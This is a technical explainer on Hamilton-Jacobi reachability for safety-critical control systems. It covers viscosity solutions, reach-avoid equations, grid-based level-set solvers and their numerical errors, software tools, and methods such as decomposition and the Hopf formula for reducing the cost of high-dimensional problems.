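A viscosity solution must pass a test at every point, including the kinks. The test uses smooth functions φ that touch V at the point without crossing it nearby, and puts the derivatives of φ into the equation in place of those of V. For the safe-set equation:

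- if φ touches V from above, then min{ l − V, ∂φ/∂t + H(x, ∇φ) } must be at least 0;
- if φ touches V from below, the same expression must be at most 0.

Where V is smooth, φ has the same derivatives as V, and the two conditions together give back the original equation. At the bead's peak, a smooth φ that touches V from above can have any slope a between −2τ and 2τ, and its time derivative is 2τ. The Hamiltonian for the wind is −|a|, so the second term is 2τ − |a|. The first term is τ². Neither term is ever negative, so the condition for touching from above holds. No smooth function can touch a sharp peak from below, so the other condition holds automatically there.

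The corresponding test for |M′| − 1 = 0 requires |φ′| − 1 to be at least 0 wherever φ touches M from below. The zigzag fails this test at its central valley, where a horizontal line touches it from below and has slope 0, so |φ′| − 1 = −1.

The tests are inequalities, so multiplying an equation by −1 changes its viscosity solutions, as *Hamilton-Jacobi equations in metric spaces* (2023) remarks. With the same test, the solution of 1 − |M′| = 0 would be |x| − 1, a negative time. The name "viscosity solution" comes from another way to find the right solution, which is to add a small diffusion term, like the viscosity of a fluid. This term rounds off the kinks, and the solution approaches the correct one as the term shrinks to zero.

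Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions published the theory of viscosity solutions in 1983. Bardi (2016), in *PDEs for differential games*, credits Evans and Souganidis with showing a year later that the value functions of differential games are viscosity solutions. Their result applied to games scored at the final moment, but safety also depends on every earlier moment.

### Freezing the trajectory

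Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin closed this gap in 2005. They wanted a proof because an earlier formulation by the same group had worked numerically but turned out to be unsound for some problems with non-convex sets. The difficulty is that the final value of l does not show a failure that is already over, which is also why backward reach sets are unsuitable for safety. For example, with 10 seconds left, a car that starts 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s and brakes fully against d = +1 finishes 45 m in front of the wall, even though it has already hit it.

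Their solution was to give the disturbance one more input, a number ω between 0 and 1 that slows the system down:

x' = ω f(x, u, d).

With ω = 1 the system moves normally, and with ω = 0 it stops completely. The disturbance can now freeze the state once it enters the failure set and hold it there until time T. In the example, freezing the car after 5 seconds, when it is 5 m beyond the wall, gives the lowest final score. That score is −5 m, the same as V.

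The proof requires showing that this extra power does not make any safe state look unsafe. Slowing or stopping the motion changes only when the system visits each state, so a frozen trajectory visits only states that the original trajectory would also visit under suitably re-timed inputs. If the original system can avoid failure, so can the one with the freezing input. Conversely, if the disturbance can force the original system into the failure set, it can also freeze the system there. The two games therefore have the same unsafe states, and the game with freezing is an ordinary game with a final score.

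The theorem of Evans and Souganidis then supplies an equation for the second game. Its Hamiltonian contains the product of ω and ∇V·f, which the disturbance wants to make as small as possible. If H is positive, it chooses ω = 0 and gets 0. If H is negative, it chooses ω = 1 and gets H. The equation is therefore

∂V/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇V)} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

For a fixed failure set, this gives the same V as the equation with l − V. The minimum with 0 prevents V from rising as the computation moves backwards from T, so once a state becomes unsafe, it stays unsafe.

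The convexity condition that Hirsch and colleagues added in July 2026 concerns states where V is exactly 0. In their counterexample, x₁' = u + d and x₂' = 1. The control can take any value from −1 to 1, but the disturbance can only be −1 or 1, and the failure set is the single point (0, 0). To hit the point, the disturbance must hold x₁ at 0. If the control starts with u = 0, the disturbance can only alternate between −1 and 1, so x₁ moves slightly to one side. The control then pushes to that side at full strength, and the disturbance can at best stop the gap from growing. Alternating faster makes the miss arbitrarily small, so V = 0, but the system never fails.

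### Adding a goal

Reach-avoid problems need a second function. Let g(x) be positive inside the goal and at most 0 outside it. The score of arriving at time s is the lower of g at that moment and the lowest l up to then, and the control can pick the best s:

V(x, t) = inf_γ sup_u max_{t ≤ s ≤ T} min{ g(x(s)), min_{t ≤ r ≤ s} l(x(r)) }.

If V is positive, the system can reach the goal by time T without failing on the way. Margellos and Lygeros adapted the freezing argument to obtain an equation for fixed goals and obstacles. In their version the freezing input is part of the control, because stopping the system when it reaches the goal serves the control objective.

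Freezing is awkward when the goal or an obstacle moves, since stopping the system does not stop its surroundings. One remedy is to make time an extra state variable, but every additional variable makes the computation much more expensive. Fisac and colleagues found an equation that avoids this. With the signs used here, it is

min{ l − V, max{ g − V, ∂V/∂t + H } } = 0, with V(x, T) = min{l, g}.

The inner maximum compares taking the present g as the result with continuing. The outer minimum keeps V from exceeding the present l. Both l and g can now depend on time. Fisac and colleagues tested the equation on a vehicle that tries to reach a moving square while a smaller square obstacle, twice as fast as the vehicle, moves towards it. They found a triangular gap behind the leading edge of the reach-avoid set, directly in the obstacle's path, where the vehicle is too slow to get out of the way.

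If the car's goal is to come within 10 m of the wall, then g = 10 − p. From 45 m at 20 m/s with 5 seconds left, the reach-avoid value is +5 m and the safety value is −5 m. The reach-avoid value is attained at p = 5, where g and l are both 5.

### One equation for several tasks

In August 2026, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues brought these problems together in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They added a third function, m(x), which is positive on a set where the system may finish at time T. In their *generalized reach-avoid* task, the system succeeds if it reaches the goal by time T or is in the finishing set at time T, and it must avoid failure until it succeeds.

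| Task | Equation | V at time T |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in a set | ∂V/∂t + H = 0 | m |
| Reach a goal | max{g − V, ∂V/∂t + H} = 0 | g |
| Avoid failure | min{l − V, ∂V/∂t + H} = 0 | l |
| Finish in a set and avoid failure | min{l − V, ∂V/∂t + H} = 0 | min{l, m} |
| Reach a goal and avoid failure first | min{l − V, max{g − V, ∂V/∂t + H}} = 0 | min{l, g} |
| Generalized reach-avoid | min{l − V, max{g − V, ∂V/∂t + H}} = 0 | min{l, max{g, m}} |

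The last two rows have the same equation and differ only at time T. The first five tasks are special cases of the sixth.

A task with two ways to succeed can have a higher value than either way has separately, so solving for each and taking the higher value is not enough. In a counterexample from the paper, a point on a line follows x' = u + d, with the control u between 0 and 1 and the disturbance d between −1 and 1. The point starts at −2 and has 4 seconds. It succeeds if it enters the interval from −1 to 1 at any time, or if it finishes below 1. If d = −1 throughout, the point never moves right, so it never enters the interval. If d = +1 throughout, it moves right by at least 4 and finishes at 2 or beyond. The disturbance can therefore prevent either kind of success, but not both at once, because a point that finishes at 1 or beyond must have entered the interval on the way. The combined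 task has a positive value even though both separate values are negative.

An engineer can also use the finishing function to join problems end to end. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues demonstrate this with a model of a patient who receives two drugs in three two-hour infusions, with two-hour breaks between them. The dynamics change abruptly whenever an infusion starts or stops. The computation begins with the last period, and the value at the start of each period becomes m for the period before it. The method applies only to finite horizons, and it does not reduce the computation needed to solve the equation when there are many state variables.

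## Solving the equation on a grid

V has a formula for the car but not for most systems, so engineers usually compute it numerically. They lay a grid over part of the state space and store one value of V at each grid point. At time T, each value equals l at that point. A program then works backwards in short steps of length Δt until it has covered the horizon. The edge of the backward reachable tube is the level set V = 0, which gives *level-set methods* their name. This edge usually runs between grid points, so the program locates it by interpolation.

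### One step backwards in time

Let τ again be the time left. As τ grows, V changes according to

∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}.

For the car, V_p and V_v are the slopes of V with respect to distance and speed. The best control adds 5|V_v| to H and the worst disturbance subtracts |V_v|, so H = −vV_p + 4|V_v|.

At the start of each step, the program computes two slopes for every state variable, D⁻ from the neighbour on the left and D⁺ from the neighbour on the right (Mitchell, 2007, *The Flexible, Extensible and Efficient Toolbox of Level Set Methods*). An *upwind* scheme uses the slope on the side the system is heading for. A car approaching the wall is heading for smaller p, so the scheme uses D⁻. With D⁺, the new V would depend on states the car has already left, and small errors would grow at every step.

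A slope taken from two adjacent points has an error roughly proportional to the grid spacing. The weighted essentially non-oscillatory (*WENO*) scheme uses six points per axis. It forms three estimates of the slope from overlapping groups of points and gives most weight to the groups where V is smoothest. This avoids the false ripples in V that would come from fitting a curve across a kink.

In many systems the upwind side is not obvious, because it depends on inputs that the program has yet to optimize. The *Lax-Friedrichs* method avoids the choice. It puts the average of D⁻ and D⁺ into H and then adds, for each state variable, the *dissipation*

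α(D⁺ − D⁻)/2,

where α is at least as large as the fastest rate at which that variable can change under the optimal inputs. For the car's distance, α = v, and the two parts combine to

−v(D⁻ + D⁺)/2 + v(D⁺ − D⁻)/2 = −vD⁻,

which is the upwind slope again.

Dissipation also deals with kinks. In the bead example, V peaks at the centre of the rail. If a grid point lies there, the slopes on its two sides are equal and opposite, so their average is 0 and H = 0. Without dissipation, V at the centre would stay at 1, and the bead would be classified as safe there even though the wind can push it off in one second. With α = 1 and grid spacing Δ, the dissipation lowers V at a rate of 2τ + Δ. The true rate is 2τ, and the excess disappears as the grid becomes finer.

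The time step has an upper limit, set by the *CFL condition* (after Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy). In *Hardware and Software Acceleration for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Bui (2021) computes this limit by dividing each α by the spacing on its axis, adding the results and taking the reciprocal. For a car at up to 30 m/s on a grid with spacings of 1 m and 1 m/s, the limit is 1/(30 + 4), or about 0.029 seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the upwind formula at 30 m/s would set the new V to −2 times the old value at the point plus 3 times its neighbour's. An error that alternates in sign from point to point would grow fivefold per step, so an error of a millionth of a metre would grow to almost 10 m after ten steps. Within the limit, errors cannot grow in this way because the new V is a weighted average of old values, plus any correction for the car's change of speed.

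Finally, the program *clamps* V by keeping the lower of the new and old values at each point. Otherwise V would rise again after the modelled car drove through the wall and reversed out. Solvers do this in slightly different ways. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) clamp V once per time step, while their reference library, hj_reachability, replaces H with min{0, H} in each of the three stages of a step.

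Before the first step, V equals p everywhere, so both slopes in p are 1, both slopes in v are 0, and there is no dissipation. For a car 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, H is −20, and a step of 0.02 seconds lowers V from 45 m to 44.6 m, compared with an exact value of 44.6008 m. The program repeats such steps until the horizon ends or V stops changing. At speeds up to 30 m/s, V stops changing after 7.5 seconds.

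### Two aircraft and a known answer

Mitchell and colleagues tested their program on a pursuit game between two identical vehicles, which is now a standard benchmark called Air3D. Each vehicle moves in a plane at a fixed speed s and controls only how fast it turns. Relative coordinates, measured from the evader, reduce the vehicles' six state variables to three: the pursuer's position (x, y) and its relative heading θ. They change according to

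x' = −s + s cos θ + ay,  y' = s sin θ − ax,  θ' = b − a,

where a is the evader's turn rate and b is the pursuer's. The terms ay and −ax are there because the pursuer's relative position rotates when the evader turns. The evader's turn rate is the control and the pursuer's is the disturbance. In the version that Weekly and Bayen use, both vehicles move at 5 m/s and turn at up to 1 radian per second, and they collide if they come within 5 m of each other, so l = √(x² + y²) − 5.

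For identical vehicles, game theory gives the best turns exactly, and these turns can be used to calculate individual points on the true edge of the tube. Mitchell and colleagues compared about 240,000 such points with their computed edge. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3 per cent of a cell. On finer grids, the largest error shrank almost in proportion to the spacing, and the average shrank faster. The largest error matters more for a safety proof, because a system may pass through the place where the error is largest.

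They then applied the same model to air traffic, using the five-mile separation rule. They computed tubes in advance for a range of speeds and turn rates and took flight data from the US traffic management system. For each pair of aircraft, they played the game twice, with each as the pursuer once, and reported a conflict if either was inside the other's tube. A controller resolved one conflict, between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and one from Anchorage to Los Angeles, by ordering the first to descend. In about 1,600 cases from the centre that controls northern California and Nevada, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

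That result is good evidence that the three-variable model suits high-altitude traffic and that the worst-case assumption does not give air traffic controllers too many warnings. It is weaker evidence that the computed edge of the tube is accurate, because airline pilots do not steer towards each other and few flights would pass close enough to the edge to expose an error of one grid cell.

### Errors on either side

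Mitchell and colleagues designed their scheme to be as accurate as possible, not to produce an outer approximation, and they warn that its error may have either sign. This is because dissipation smooths V, which lowers peaks and fills in valleys. Lowering a peak makes safe states look unsafe, which only reduces the room to manoeuvre, but filling in a valley can make unsafe states look safe, a *false-safe error*. The grid can also miss a failure set entirely. If a post 10 cm wide stands midway between two grid points one metre apart, l is 0.45 m at both points, and interpolating between them misses the post.

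The problem remains despite convergence theorems. Crandall and Lions proved in 1984 that the error of a *monotone* scheme, one in which raising a value at one time step never lowers a value at the next, is at most a constant times the square root of Δt. Cutting that bound by a factor of ten requires a time step a hundred times shorter. WENO schemes are not monotone, so the theorem does not cover them.

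In practice, engineers refine the grid and check that the result stops changing noticeably. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) compares two grid computations of the same reach-avoid set, using 50 to 300 points per axis. At 300 points, the largest gap between the two computed boundaries is smaller than the grid spacing. This agreement is reassuring, but both boundaries could still lie on the wrong side of the true one.

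Seemingly minor numerical settings can also shift the tube's computed boundary. On a pursuit problem with four state variables, Weekly and Bayen's tube was at first more than 7 per cent smaller than the one from hj_reachability on the same grid. The two programs added different amounts of dissipation and extrapolated V differently beyond the edge of the grid, which the tube touched. When both settings were matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6 per cent.

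If the error in V is known to be at most E, an engineer can label a state safe only when its computed V is above E. *HJ-Gauss*, which estimates V from random samples, does this and leaves a state undetermined when its computed V is between −E and E. Its guarantee holds with a chosen probability, and part of E does not shrink however long the computation runs.

### Bounds that hold at every resolution

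In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (November 2025), Tabbara, Badr and Sibai instead compute a lower and an upper bound on V for each grid cell, so that the true value at every state in the cell lies between them. Their systems move in discrete time steps and have no disturbance.

The method requires bounds on how quickly l and the dynamics can vary from state to state. In the car example with d = 0 and time steps of 0.3 seconds, consider a cell that extends 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s either side of 45 m and 20 m/s. Since l = p, l lies between 44.5 m and 45.5 m throughout the cell. Under full braking, the centre of the cell moves to 39.225 m and 18.5 m/s in one step. Two states that differ by at most 0.5 in each variable differ by at most 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 in each after the step, so every state in the cell lands in a box that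 extends 0.65 either side of that point. The box touches four cells, centred at 39 m or 40 m and at 18 m/s or 19 m/s.

The program makes such a list for each cell and each control. It then computes the lower bound V̲ by assuming that the system always moves to the worst cell on the list:

V̲(cell) = min{ lowest l in the cell, max over controls of min over listed cells of V̲ }.

The upper bound uses the highest l in the cell and the best cell on the list. The program starts from the bounds on l and repeats both updates until the bounds stop changing. The bounds are valid on any grid because the true next state is always in one of the listed cells. A whole cell is safe if its lower bound is positive and unsafe if its upper bound is at most 0. The program splits each remaining cell in two and tries again. An engineer can treat any cells still undecided at the end as unsafe.

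A coarse grid therefore makes the result less certain but still correct, although the loss of certainty can be large. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the car in the example would lose only 0.5 m/s per step, so the list would still include cells at 20 m/s. The lower bound would then have to allow for the possibility that the car brakes fully and never slows down.

For a vehicle with constant speed and limited steering, Tabbara and colleagues used 1.7 million cells and proved about 56 per cent of them safe and 27 per cent unsafe. They simulated 1,000 steps from a random state in each safe cell, and none of the runs broke its bound. On systems with two to four state variables, their reach-avoid version classified between 88 and 98 per cent of the state space. On a five-variable bicycle model, it ran out of memory on an 18 GB laptop after classifying 11.5 per cent.

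The guarantee also has a narrower scope than the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. It does not cover what happens between time steps, and a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m in 0.3 seconds. Tabbara and colleagues leave continuous time to future work. Proving a cell unsafe also requires either a finite list of controls or a larger box that allows for the controls in between.

### Memory, time and software

With 100 points per axis and 4 bytes per value, V alone takes up the following amounts of memory.

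| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |

Relative coordinates thus reduce the memory needed for the two-vehicle problem from 4 TB to 4 MB. Computing time grows faster than memory as the grid gets finer, because the CFL condition also shortens the time step. Halving the spacing multiplies the work by 16 with three state variables and by 128 with six.

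Most of the available programs use the same basic method.

| Program | Language | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| ToolboxLS | MATLAB | any number of dimensions in principle; slopes up to fifth order |
| helperOC | MATLAB | sets up reachability problems for ToolboxLS |
| BEACLS | C++ and CUDA | faster, but harder to set up |
| OptimizedDP | Python and HeteroCL | up to six dimensions |
| hj_reachability | Python (JAX) | runs on graphics processors |
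| *LevelSetPy* (2025) | Python | runs on graphics processors |

Mitchell released ToolboxLS in 2004 and restricted it to regular grids that cover the whole region. This keeps the code simple, but ToolboxLS can't save work by computing V only near the edge of the tube. Mitchell (2007) calls four or more dimensions a challenge in *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods (Version 1.1)*. Bui found that ToolboxLS stores every intermediate quantity for the whole grid, and wrote OptimizedDP to finish one grid point at a time. On a 16-thread processor, OptimizedDP solved a four-variable problem with 60 points per axis in 19 seconds, against 196 seconds for ToolboxLS. A six-variable problem took a day with only 25 points per axis, a spacing of about 4 m on an axis 100 m long. Bui considers six variables the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory.

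### Computing the tube during operation

Because the computation was slow, engineers usually ran it once in advance and stored the result as a lookup table. The table is valid only for the dynamics, obstacles and disturbance bounds they assumed. If the road becomes wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s in the worst case, but the old table still lists 60 m as safe.

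Weekly and Bayen's solver is fast enough to recompute the tube while a robot is moving. It uses the standard method, with WENO slopes, Lax-Friedrichs dissipation and a clamp, but does almost all its work inside a graphics processor's fast cache. A three-variable grid with 101 points per axis needs 4 MB, and the cache on their card holds 40 MB.

| Problem | Points per axis | Hardware | Tubes per second |
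|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 51 | workstation card | 112 |
| Air3D | 101 | workstation card | 9.8 |
| Air3D | 41 | embedded board | 66 |
| Air3D | 51 | embedded board | 35 |
| Four-variable pursuit | 31 | workstation card | 61 |
| Four-variable pursuit | 51 | workstation card | 4.5 |

The highest rates need coarse grids. An axis with 41 points across 40 m has one-metre cells, so an error of one cell is a metre. These rates also rely on 32-bit arithmetic, which can change the label of states very close to the edge. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band there as uncertain.

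Recomputing the tube updates the safety boundary to match the latest estimates of wind, friction and obstacles, but it cannot make the current state safe again if a change has already made it unsafe. If the road turns wet when a car is 60 m from the wall, the car goes from having 10 m to spare to being 40 m short of the distance it needs to stop. To guarantee safety through such a change, the engineer must include it in the model beforehand, for example by assuming wet-road braking throughout.

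There is little evidence so far from robots that use a recomputed tube for safety. In 2021 Bui used a four-variable solver on a programmable chip to steer a small robot car around obstacles, one of which a person kept moving. The solver took about a quarter of a second per tube. Weekly and Bayen's demonstration is a simulation in which six quadcopters respond to wildfires in shifting wind. The solver computes which quadcopter can reach each place first, so the simulation tests dispatch rather than collision avoidance. They say the most direct test still to be done is a trial against precomputed and neural-network alternatives, with disturbances that change during the mission. For systems with more than four state variables, they recommend splitting the problem into smaller ones or approximating V with a neural network.

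## Reducing the cost of high-dimensional problems

A quadcopter model can easily have ten state variables, and a grid with 100 points per axis would then have 10²⁰ points, too many for even faster hardware to handle. Several methods avoid the full grid by exploiting structure in the system or the failure set. Depending on the method and the problem, the result may be exact, err on the side of caution, or label unsafe states safe.

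### Splitting the system into smaller ones

Consider a car that drives across a plane at 1 m/s and can only steer. Its state consists of its position (x, y) and its heading θ:

x' = cos θ,  y' = sin θ,  θ' = u, with u between −1 and 1 radian per second.

The rates of change of x and y both depend on θ, but x and y do not affect each other's rates of change. Chen and colleagues call the pairs (x, θ) and (y, θ) *self-contained subsystems*, groups of variables whose rates of change depend only on the inputs and on variables in the same group. The groups may share variables, such as θ here, and the control.

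Two grids of 100² points, or 20,000 in total, can then replace one grid of 100³, or a million. Suppose the car must not be inside a square post, where x and y are both between −0.5 and 0.5, at a given time t. The post corresponds to

l = max{ |x| − 0.5, |y| − 0.5 }.

A program computes V₁(x, θ) for the first term alone and V₂(y, θ) for the second, and the combined value is

V = max{V₁, V₂}.

This is exact because the car misses the post if some steering takes either x or y outside the post's range, regardless of the other coordinate. For example, a car at (−0.9, 0.45) heading in the direction of increasing x cannot keep x out of the post's range for half a second, so V₁ is −0.08 m. It can bring y to 0.57 by turning left as hard as possible, so V₂ is 0.07 m. The combined value is 0.07 m, and the car clears the post.

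Chen and colleagues compared the two computations for a car of this kind and could not tell the resulting sets apart. With 251 points per axis, the three-variable grid took about 80 minutes and the two smaller grids took about 30 seconds. The smaller grids are also slightly more accurate, because numerical dissipation increases with the number of variables.

A six-variable model of a quadcopter doing backflips splits into two overlapping groups of four variables. One group contains the horizontal position and speed, the other contains the vertical position and speed, and both contain the tilt and its rate of change. A ten-variable model of a quadcopter near hover splits into groups of four, four and two that share no variables, controls or disturbances. These groups are fully separate because the model leaves out any effect of the tilt on vertical motion.

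### When the pieces do not fit together

Recombination can go badly wrong if failure in either piece counts as failure of the whole. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, give the example

x₁' = x₁ + u,  x₂' = x₂ − u, with u between −1 and 1,

where both variables must stay between −1 and 1. Each piece is easy to control on its own: u = −x₁ holds x₁ still, and u = x₂ holds x₂ still. Recombining the pieces therefore labels the whole square safe. But the control cancels out of the sum x₁ + x₂, which grows exponentially unless it is exactly 0. From (0.9, 0.9), the sum passes 2, its highest value in the square, after about a tenth of a second. The only states that are safe for ever lie on the diagonal x₂ = −x₁.

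The error arises because the two pieces need different values of the same control. It disappears if each piece has its own control.

| Failure at time t means that | Control | Recombined set for time t, without disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| both pieces are in their failure regions | shared or separate | exact |
| either piece is in its failure region | separate | exact |
| either piece is in its failure region | shared | can label unsafe states safe |

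*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) calls the states with wrong values "leaking corners". These also occur when the system has to reach a goal in both pieces at once. The paper's running example is a point that moves on a plane with a limit on its total speed. If the limit is 1 m/s and the goal is 3 m away along one axis and 4 m along the other, each piece is solved as if the full speed were available to it, so the recombined answer is 4 seconds, but the 5 m straight line takes 5 seconds. He and colleagues prove a condition that every leaking corner must satisfy, and use it to correct V locally instead of solving the whole problem again. They also point out that leaking corners can occur without decomposition. If an engineer computes one tube for each of two obstacles on a full grid and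 merges them, the result can be wrong in the same way, because the manoeuvre that avoids one obstacle may lead into the other.

A safety proof needs a tube, and recombining tubes adds a timing problem. A car may cross the post's range of x early and its range of y later without touching the post. The two smaller tubes record that each crossing happens but not when, so their overlap can include safe states. The overlap is still a valid outer approximation because it contains every unsafe state, since a car that cannot avoid the post cannot avoid either range.

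Chen and colleagues instead recombine the sets for each exact time and take their union. This union can miss unsafe states even when none of the sets is empty, the condition under which they state that it equals the true tube. In Mitchell's example of a point that always moves left, the starting state 1 is unsafe but belongs to none of the exact-time sets. Adding a second, distant failure region, [−200, −100], keeps all the sets non-empty over a horizon of a few seconds, but state 1 is still in none of them. The proof wrongly assumes that if one control leads into the failure set at some moment, every control does. Their tube for the steered car did match the one from the full grid.

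When the same disturbance affects both pieces, the recombined set is too large, and therefore cautious, even when it is computed for an exact time. Suppose a balloon drifts with x' = d and y' = d, where d is between −1 and 1, near the same post as before. From (1.5, −1.5), a wind of −1 brings x to the edge of the post in one second, and a wind of +1 brings y to the edge in the same time. The recombined set therefore includes this state. But no wind can do both, because x − y stays at 3, while every point in the post has x − y of at most 1. If each piece has its own disturbance, the result is exact again.

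The shape of the failure set also matters, because ranges of x and y can describe a square post but not a round one. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) handles such cases by projecting the failure set onto each group of variables, which amounts to drawing a box around the post. The result is cautious, since the box has 27 per cent more area than the circle inside it.

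Researchers disagree about how many systems split in this way. Chen and colleagues consider loosely coupled parts common, especially in vehicles, whereas *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) calls self-contained subsystems "a strong assumption". The two-vehicle benchmark Air3D does not split because its axes turn with the evader, which makes each position coordinate affect the other. Axes fixed to the ground would remove that coupling, but the model would then need both headings, and each piece would have three variables, as many as the original model.

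### Leaving variables out

An engineer who accepts a larger reachable tube can still reduce the dimension of a system that does not split into subsystems. Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, remove a variable from the state and treat it as an additional disturbance. The disturbance can take any value the variable could have, so the smaller model still includes every real trajectory.

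The tube grows because the disturbance can follow sequences of values that the removed variable never could. Suppose an engineer removes speed from the model of the car approaching the wall, and knows only that it is between 0 and 30 m/s. The model becomes p' = −v, where v is now a disturbance. It no longer includes braking, so the worst case is a constant 30 m/s. Over 7.5 seconds, every state within 225 m of the wall is classed as unsafe, although the real car can stop from 30 m/s in 112.5 m. Over an unlimited horizon, every state is classed as unsafe, however far it is from the wall.

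Removing a variable loses much less accuracy when the others capture most of the motion. Mitchell and Tomlin removed the relative heading from the two-vehicle problem and computed a tube for the relative position alone. This took less than a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for all three variables, even though the two-variable grid was finer. To within the grid's resolution, the tube contained exactly the positions that are unsafe for at least one heading, which is the best any method without the heading could achieve. Without the heading, however, the evader must keep the same distance from every pursuer. If both vehicles fly in the same direction, the true unsafe region is only the collision circle, but the projected region also includes positions that would be unsafe in a head-on approach.

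To limit the growth of the overestimate, a program can compute several projections and intersect them. Each projection then restricts the values of the variables missing from the others. Mitchell and Tomlin tried this on a ball that circles an axis. The projection onto the plane of the motion stayed a circle, but a projection onto a plane containing the axis grew into a rectangle within half a turn. When they tilted the axis by 45 degrees, so that none of the projections lined up with the motion, the overestimate became much larger.

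The guarantee holds if the missing variable has a fixed range, as the heading does. If the range depends on the other projections, it changes with the state and time, a case the usual theorems do not cover. Mitchell and Tomlin therefore presented the general claim as a conjecture supported by their numerical results.

### Solving for one state at a time

A grid method computes V everywhere, even if the engineer needs only its value at the system's current state. For some games scored by l at the final moment, the *Hopf formula* gives that value directly.

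The formula is easiest to understand through flat functions. If l is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, each plane that touches it from below stays below it everywhere. Let q be the slope of such a plane. The plane is q·x − l*(q), where

l*(q) = max over y of { q·y − l(y) }

is how far the plane has to be lowered to fit under l. With a flat score, both sides always want to push in the same directions, so the game is easy to solve. If H depends only on the slope, the value with τ seconds left is q·x − l*(q) + τH(q). The real score is never lower than the flat one, so this is a lower bound on V. The Hopf formula takes the highest of these bounds:

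V(x, τ) = max over q of { q·x − l*(q) + τH(q) }.

For the formula to be exact, l must be convex, and H must be continuous and depend only on the slope (*Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, 2016).

Suppose a pursuer moves at up to 2 m/s and an evader at up to 1 m/s, both in any direction, and the evader fails if they are within 1 m of each other. If x is their relative position, l = |x| − 1. A plane steeper than 1 does not fit under l, and for all others l*(q) = 1. The Hamiltonian is H(q) = |q| − 2|q| = −|q|, so

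V = max over |q| ≤ 1 of { q·x − 1 − τ|q| }.

At a separation of 10 m with 4 seconds left, the best q has length 1 and points along x, so V = 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 m. The calculation is the same for any number of variables. With ten variables, the program searches for the ten numbers that make up the best q instead of computing values at 10²⁰ grid points, and it can solve for each state independently.

The search is simplest when H is concave, as it is here, because any local maximum is then a global maximum. If H is not concave, the search may stop at a lower local maximum. The resulting error is conservative, since every q gives a lower bound.

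Linear systems, of the form x' = Ax + Bu + Cd, do not meet the condition as they stand, because their H depends on the state. A change of variables removes the dependence. Let z = e^{Aτ}x, the state in which the system would finish if both inputs were zero from now on. Only the inputs can change z. For the car approaching the wall, the first component of z is the distance left after coasting for the remaining time, p − vτ. Since l = p is already flat, only one q is possible, and the inputs contribute 2τ². The result is

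V = p − vτ + 2τ²,

the distance that section 3's formula gives when time runs out before the car stops.

Bansal and colleagues report that this approach can solve linear problems in real time at any chosen state. *Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (2017) uses it for high-dimensional pursuit games and leaves nonlinear systems to future work.

The approach has weaknesses for safety proofs. After the change of variables, H usually varies with time, and if both sides have inputs, the formula may then give only a lower bound on V. *Upper and Lower Bounds for a Class of Constrained Linear Time-Varying Games* (2025) constructs functions that bound V from above and below for such games. A convex l also makes the failure set convex, so the set cannot consist of two separate posts. Solving for each post separately reintroduces the leaking corners.

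The more serious weakness is that the formula considers only the state at the final moment. Taking the lowest value over all shorter horizons is correct for the car, because full braking is best at every moment. In general, it gives the union of the exact-time sets, which can miss unsafe states. When the target is a goal to reach, the corresponding step is harmless, because a system that can be in the goal at one particular time can reach it by the deadline.

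### Treating nonlinearity as a disturbance

*Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) extends the Hopf approach to nonlinear systems. The method replaces the system with a linear model and treats the model's error as an additional bounded disturbance chosen by an adversary. If the controller can succeed against every error within the bound, it can succeed against the actual one. The result is therefore conservative but still guaranteed, provided that the bound holds wherever the system can go within the time horizon.

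Air drag on the car shows how much caution this adds. Suppose drag slows the car by 0.001v², or 0.4 m/s² at 20 m/s. For speeds between 0 and 20 m/s, the straight line 0.02v overstates the drag by at most 0.1 m/s². The linear model is therefore

v' = u + d − 0.02v + e, with e between 0 and 0.1.

| Model | Worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| exact drag | 47.7 m |
| linear model, valid up to 20 m/s | 48.0 m |
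| linear model, valid up to 40 m/s | 48.5 m |
| no drag | 50 m |

The linear model introduces an error of about 0.4 m, much less than ignoring drag altogether. Doubling the range of speeds quadruples the largest error, so the envelope is tightest when the system stays within a small region.

Steering is harder to handle because the car's motion depends on cos θ. If the heading can range over a full circle, no straight line approximates the cosine with a smaller maximum error than the constant zero. The error is then as large as the car's speed, so the adversary can cancel all of the car's motion along that axis. Engineers can shorten the horizon or divide the headings into smaller ranges, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

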